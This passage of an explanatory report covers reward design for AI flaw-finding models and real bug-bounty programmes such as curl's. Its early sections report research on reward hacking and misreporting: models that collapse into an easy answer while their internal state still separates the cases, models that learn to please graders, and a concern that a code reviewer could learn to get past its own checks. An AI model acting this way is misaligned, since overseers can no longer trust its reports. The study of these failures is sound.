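They also tested how much the check itself contributes. In some of the logic-puzzle runs, they replaced it with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start of training but did not depend on whether the evidence was valid. In nine pairs of runs with a bounty below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed into the easy answer, while five of the nine runs with a real check stayed honest or recovered. A real check rewards the model for getting better at producing evidence, which raises p and can lift p × r above b before the model stops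 trying.

Setting the reward too high caused false alarms. When p × r was three times b, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before RL. Some of this follows from the incentive, since a reporter facing those rewards should flag any program with more than a one-in-three chance of being buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the drop to updates on buggy programs that also changed the answers on correct ones. When p × r was twice b, the models judged correct programs about as well as before RL.

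A developer who wants a low bounty can start training with a higher one. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained at a low bounty from the start ended up giving honest answers 20% to 47% of the time. Models that first went through a phase that paid only for valid evidence, and then trained at the same low bounty, ended up at 78% to 82%.

### One checker for training and another for use

A checker that is too strict for people to use may still be a good training reward. OpenAI's code-review team accepts over-sensitive checks when it trains models to write code, because catching errors matters more there than avoiding false alarms. These checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code wouldn't have. For the reviewer that comments on engineers' work, the team accepts lower recall in exchange for higher precision.

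Rejecting some good code at random mostly slows learning, while accepting a certain kind of bad code can teach the model to produce it. But if a strict checker always rejects some kinds of good code, the model can learn to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this could make a model's work overly cautious or stylised.

In use, engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it doesn't measure precision, because an engineer may change code to satisfy a wrong comment or ignore a right one about something trivial. On code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, 46% of comments led to a change, compared with 53% on code written by people. The reviewer and the agent are the same underlying model, so the team watches for signs that the model is learning to get past its own checks. The team has seen none so far, but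 it has only indirect measures.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Besides specific tricks, a model can learn the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming style. If a model comes to believe that its grader prefers a certain way of writing loops and starts writing them that way, it may be seeking reward, or it may assume that the user shares the preference.

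They separated the two by training versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, on invented documents that described a conflict between what the grader rewards and what users or developers want. The versions came from different stages of one RL run without safety training. Later versions more often did what the grader rewards, which suggests that RL had strengthened the tendency.

That result comes from a single run of one model, and the experiment didn't involve finding flaws. But it is a reason to be cautious about any checker that is itself a trained model. A flaw-finder might describe bugs in the way most likely to get its judge's approval, even when it has evidence that they aren't real. Bottman and Oblomkov found that such evidence can survive inside a model. In the logic-puzzle models that had collapsed into giving the easy answer, a simple test of their internal state could still distinguish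 the two kinds of puzzle.

A developer should therefore not rely on the training judge to measure progress. A second judge helps, but a model that has learned what graders generally like may satisfy both judges, so people need to check some of the flags too. The developer could also apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to the flaw-finder. One copy would learn from invented documents that its checker favours reports of memory errors while the software's owners care most about weak passwords, and another copy would learn the reverse. If each copy mostly reports what it was taught its checker favours, the developer has reason to distrust any of the flaw-finder's flags that no independent test can confirm.

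## Judging whether a running scheme works

After choosing its checker, bounty and charge, a programme still has to find out whether they work, and its own records can be misleading. The best-documented case is curl, the free data-transfer tool, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written publicly about each stage.

### curl's bounty, 2019 to 2026

curl began paying for confirmed security flaws in April 2019 and stopped on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Over that time, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in payments, or roughly $1,150 per flaw. A wrong report cost its sender nothing except a lower reputation score on HackerOne.

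For years, about 15% of the reports curl received described real security flaws. By early 2024 that came to 64 of 415 reports, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The share of confirmed flaws began to fall in late 2024 and dropped below 5% in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were obvious AI-written junk, which he calls slop. Many of the other wrong reports probably came from AI too, but he could not tell which.

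Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. One report in 20 was correct, so the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for each real flaw. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes several remedies Stenberg tried before he gave up on the bounty. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He decided against an entry fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real finds.

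He expected that ending payments would also drive away some skilled researchers. At least one skilled researcher, Joshua Rogers, who uses AI to find bugs, thought ending them was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

The early signs were contradictory. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. He later reported that the number of reports had dropped sharply, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which may have put people off. GitHub's reporting tools didn't suit the team, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports that followed were much better.

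| Period | Bounty | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to early 2024 | Yes | 415 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | About two a week in the first half | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The curl project had more work even though a larger share of its reports were confirmed. Of every 100 reports it received in 2025, about five described real flaws and 95 did not. After the volume doubled and the confirmed share rose to 15.5%, it received 31 reports of real flaws and 169 others in the time it had previously taken to receive 100. Reports that led to no security fix therefore rose by almost 80%, and each real flaw also needed a repair and a public advisory.

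By May, more than one report was arriving a day. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his time on them and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his working hours. The team refused all security reports in July so its members could rest. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws.

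### Did removing the money improve the reports?

Junk reports to curl stopped soon after it ended its payments, but better AI tools could also explain the change. The tools were improving over the same months, and projects that had not copied curl saw the same change. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen it too. One of those projects was Mozilla's Firefox, which still offered bounties. VulnCheck (2026), a security company that accepts flaw reports, also saw its submissions start as slop and then improve, with no drop in volume.

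In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used AI models, with human checks, to classify 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. About 3,000 of the reports showed signs of AI use. Among those on which maintainers had reached a verdict, the share judged valid rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter, after allowing for differences between projects. The study covered bug reports of all kinds, few of them likely to earn a bounty, so a change in payments can hardly explain the rise.

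Money does not fully explain the flood of reports in 2025 either. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. A maintainer in the audience at one of Stenberg's talks said reports had risen 600% at a project that had never paid bounties.

The bounty may still have mattered, because a top prize of $10,000 makes even a wild guess worth sending. Ending the payments could have driven away the worst senders while better tools improved everyone else's reports. curl's history is equally consistent with that explanation and with the money having made no difference.

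Separating the two causes would require comparing projects that stopped paying with similar ones that continued, on the same platform and over the same months. Suppose the confirmed share rose from 5% to 16% where payments stopped and from 5% to 13% where they continued. Better tools and anything else that affected both groups would account for about eight points of the first group's rise, and the end of payments for about three.

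Comparing the two groups works only if they would otherwise have changed in the same way. curl is a poor test because it had an unusually bad year, and such years tend to be followed by better ones anyway. The comparison group may also be shrinking, because the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid curl's rewards and those of other projects, paused its payouts, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 11 April 2026. The most reliable method would be for a platform to randomly choose which willing projects suspend their bounties, and when.

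The comparison should also count confirmed flaws, because a project could raise its precision while losing half its real finds. That did not happen at curl, which had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026 by November, nearly as many as in almost seven years of bounties. But some of the 81 came from searches that AI companies ran.

### Keeping the measure the same

Precision also depends on the checker's standard. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed security flaws. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five (11%). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the facts reversed, so following its advice would have created the reported flaw.

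The 11% is lower than the share in spring, but curl had meanwhile become stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw. If any real defect counts, the scanner was right 41 times out of 45, or 91%. To compare one year with another, a programme should keep a sample of old reports and have the same people judge old and new ones together, without seeing the dates.

Unresolved reports cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues sent maintainers 53 reports of their own, after testing each one carefully. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. The acceptance rate is 95% if only decided reports are counted, but 70% if all are. In the wider study, the undecided share of AI-involved reports grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026, so part of the apparent improvement could come from maintainers leaving doubtful cases open.

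### Other responses in 2026

GitHub kept its bounty but restructured it in July, with lower public rates, a better-paid tier for proven researchers and a required minimum accuracy record. It said the queue was growing and it wanted to reward better reports, not more of them. It also replaced its payment ranges, which left researchers unsure what they would earn and made extra work for staff, with fixed amounts.

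A simple before-and-after comparison of GitHub's reports would be misleading. Reports sent before 27 July kept the old rates, so people had a reason to submit early, and volume would probably have fallen afterwards under any new rules. Moving the best researchers to a separate tier also changes the averages. Suppose they send 30% of reports and are right 60% of the time, while everyone else is right 10% of the time. When the best researchers leave the public programme, its precision drops from 25% to 10%, although nobody has become less accurate.

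Zcash Community Grants, the committee that funded vulnerability bounties for the cryptocurrency project Zcash, has stopped paying them. In *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program* (2026), it complained of duplicate and speculative reports that engineers still had to read carefully, but it gave no figures. The committee still accepts private reports and now funds professional audits and AI-assisted searches.

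The committee cited curl as a precedent, noting that the slop there had largely disappeared after the incentives changed. For the reasons above, this is weak support for closing a programme. Zcash may also have had a problem that changing the price could not fix. In the replies, a reporter with several accepted findings complained that the maintainers had downgraded one of them under criteria they introduced after receiving it. The reporter quoted a maintainer as saying that nobody had consulted the maintainers about the bounty rules and that, as far as he knew, the promised independent review panel did not exist.

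The Ethereum Foundation's experience suggests that junk reports appear even without a bounty. Its security team runs AI agents on Ethereum's code, separately from the programme in which outsiders burn ether to submit a report. The agents have found real flaws, including one that let an attacker remotely crash part of the network software. But most of their candidates are "wrong, duplicate, or out of scope", according to *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026).

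The team counts a candidate as a finding only if its demonstration works against the real code when someone other than the demonstration's author runs it. This catches several recurring mistakes, such as reporting a crash that happens only in a test build, or passing a function a value that no outside attacker could get to it.

Baxevanis declined to publish the team's acceptance rates because they would reflect the code more than the method. When the agents search mature, heavily audited software, almost none of their findings pass the checks. A drop in precision can therefore mean that few flaws are left.

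### Matching the symptom to the setting

Since one pattern can have several causes, a programme should take a further measurement before it changes anything.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Measurement that would confirm it | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flags, falling precision | People are sending cheap guesses, unless few flaws are left or the standard has risen | Precision for newcomers and regulars separately, with old and new reports judged by one standard | Require a demonstration or raise the charge |
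| Fewer flags, rising precision, unknown misses | Reporters are holding back doubtful flags that are worth checking | Recall on planted cases, or a random check of unflagged items | Lower the charge |
| Skilled reporters leaving | The pay is too low or too slow, or the rules are too much trouble | The share of last year's best reporters who still send reports, and how long they wait for payment | Raise the bounty, pay sooner or exempt them from limits |
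| Disputes over rejections | The checker makes too many mistakes, or the rules are unclear | A second opinion on a random sample of rejections, from someone who hasn't seen the first | Clarify the rules, add an appeal and pause charges for the disputed category |
| Stated probabilities bunching just above a threshold | Reporters state whatever gets a flag checked | The share of the bunched flags that prove right | Let the chance of a check rise gradually, and scale a proper scoring rule to match |

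Suppose a programme checks every flag with a stated probability of at least 5% and ignores the rest. It receives 400 flags at 5% or 6% but only 30 at 3% or 4%. If eight of the 400 prove right, reporters are probably inflating 2% guesses to 5% to get them checked. If about 20 prove right, the bunching just above the threshold is harmless and may only mean that people like round numbers.

The loss of skilled reporters is easy to overlook because those who stay face less competition and do better individually. In the main example from Oyama and colleagues, stricter rules drive out about two-thirds of the experts, and each remaining expert's chance of being first to a severe flaw rises by 36%. A platform that tracks average earnings or success per researcher would see an improvement while more flaws go unreported. It should instead track the total number of valid severe reports.

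Oyama and colleagues also give a test for whether a new rule has helped. It has if the savings in checks and bounties exceed the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the cost of an attack. Suppose a rule saves $300,000 a year, severe reports fall by four, and an attack would cost $50,000. The lost protection is worth at most $200,000, so the company is better off. If the rule saved only $100,000, the test would be inconclusive, since attackers won't find every flaw that goes unreported.

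Counting successful attacks is too slow a way to detect the damage. By their calculation, a company could detect a 60% drop in severe reports after about 13 such reports, but it would need at least 112 successful attacks to detect the resulting 41% increase in attacks.

### Trials before launch

The easiest trial is to apply the new prices to old reports. If curl had paid $1,000 for each report of a real security flaw and charged $52 for each of the others, the senders of its first 415 reports would have received $64,000 and paid about $18,000, a gain of about $110 per report. In 2025, when 5% of reports were real flaws, the average gain would have been close to zero, so the charge would barely have discouraged people from sending a typical report that year.

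The replay also shows that 77 of the 351 charges would have gone to people whose reports were useful to the project even though they weren't security flaws. A programme could fix that before launch by charging nothing for such reports. A replay can't predict behaviour, because people would have sent different reports if a charge had existed.

A developer of an AI reward function can run the same kind of trial on the model's saved answers to see whether staying silent, padding or inventing flaws would score highest.

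Next, the programme can pay trusted people to try to cheat the scheme. They might invent evidence, split one flaw into several reports, exaggerate its severity or come back under a new name. A report to curl in May 2025 would be a good model for the invented evidence. It included output from a fake debugging session, which described a function that did not exist. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

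If the testers send 60 fabricated reports and the checker accepts none, the programme can be about 95% confident that the checker accepts fewer than 5% of them. Above that rate, inventing flags pays at these prices. The result applies only to the kinds of fabrication the testers tried. The programme should also include reports of real flaws, since a checker that rejects everything would pass this test too.

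Only a trial with real reporters can show how they respond to a charge. The programme could randomly assign them to pay nothing, $52 or $100 for a false alarm, then compare the groups on confirmed severe flaws, hours of checking and the number of skilled people who keep reporting. It has to assign people rather than individual reports, or someone could save doubtful flags for days when false alarms are free. It also has to verify identities, or people in the $100 group will open new accounts until they land in the group that pays nothing.

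To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in precision from 5% to 15%, such a trial needs about 140 reports in each of two groups. Detecting a rise from 15% to 20% takes about 900 in each. The actual numbers are higher because several reports from one person give less information than the same number from different people. At two reports a week, curl would have needed almost three years for even the smaller trial. A platform that hosts hundreds of programmes could finish it much sooner.

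The programme should decide in advance what result would end the trial, such as severe finds falling by half in the groups that pay a charge. It should also keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old terms after launch. If a new AI model changes everyone's reports at once, as seems to have happened in early 2026, the programme can still measure the effect of its own rules by comparing people on the old and new terms.
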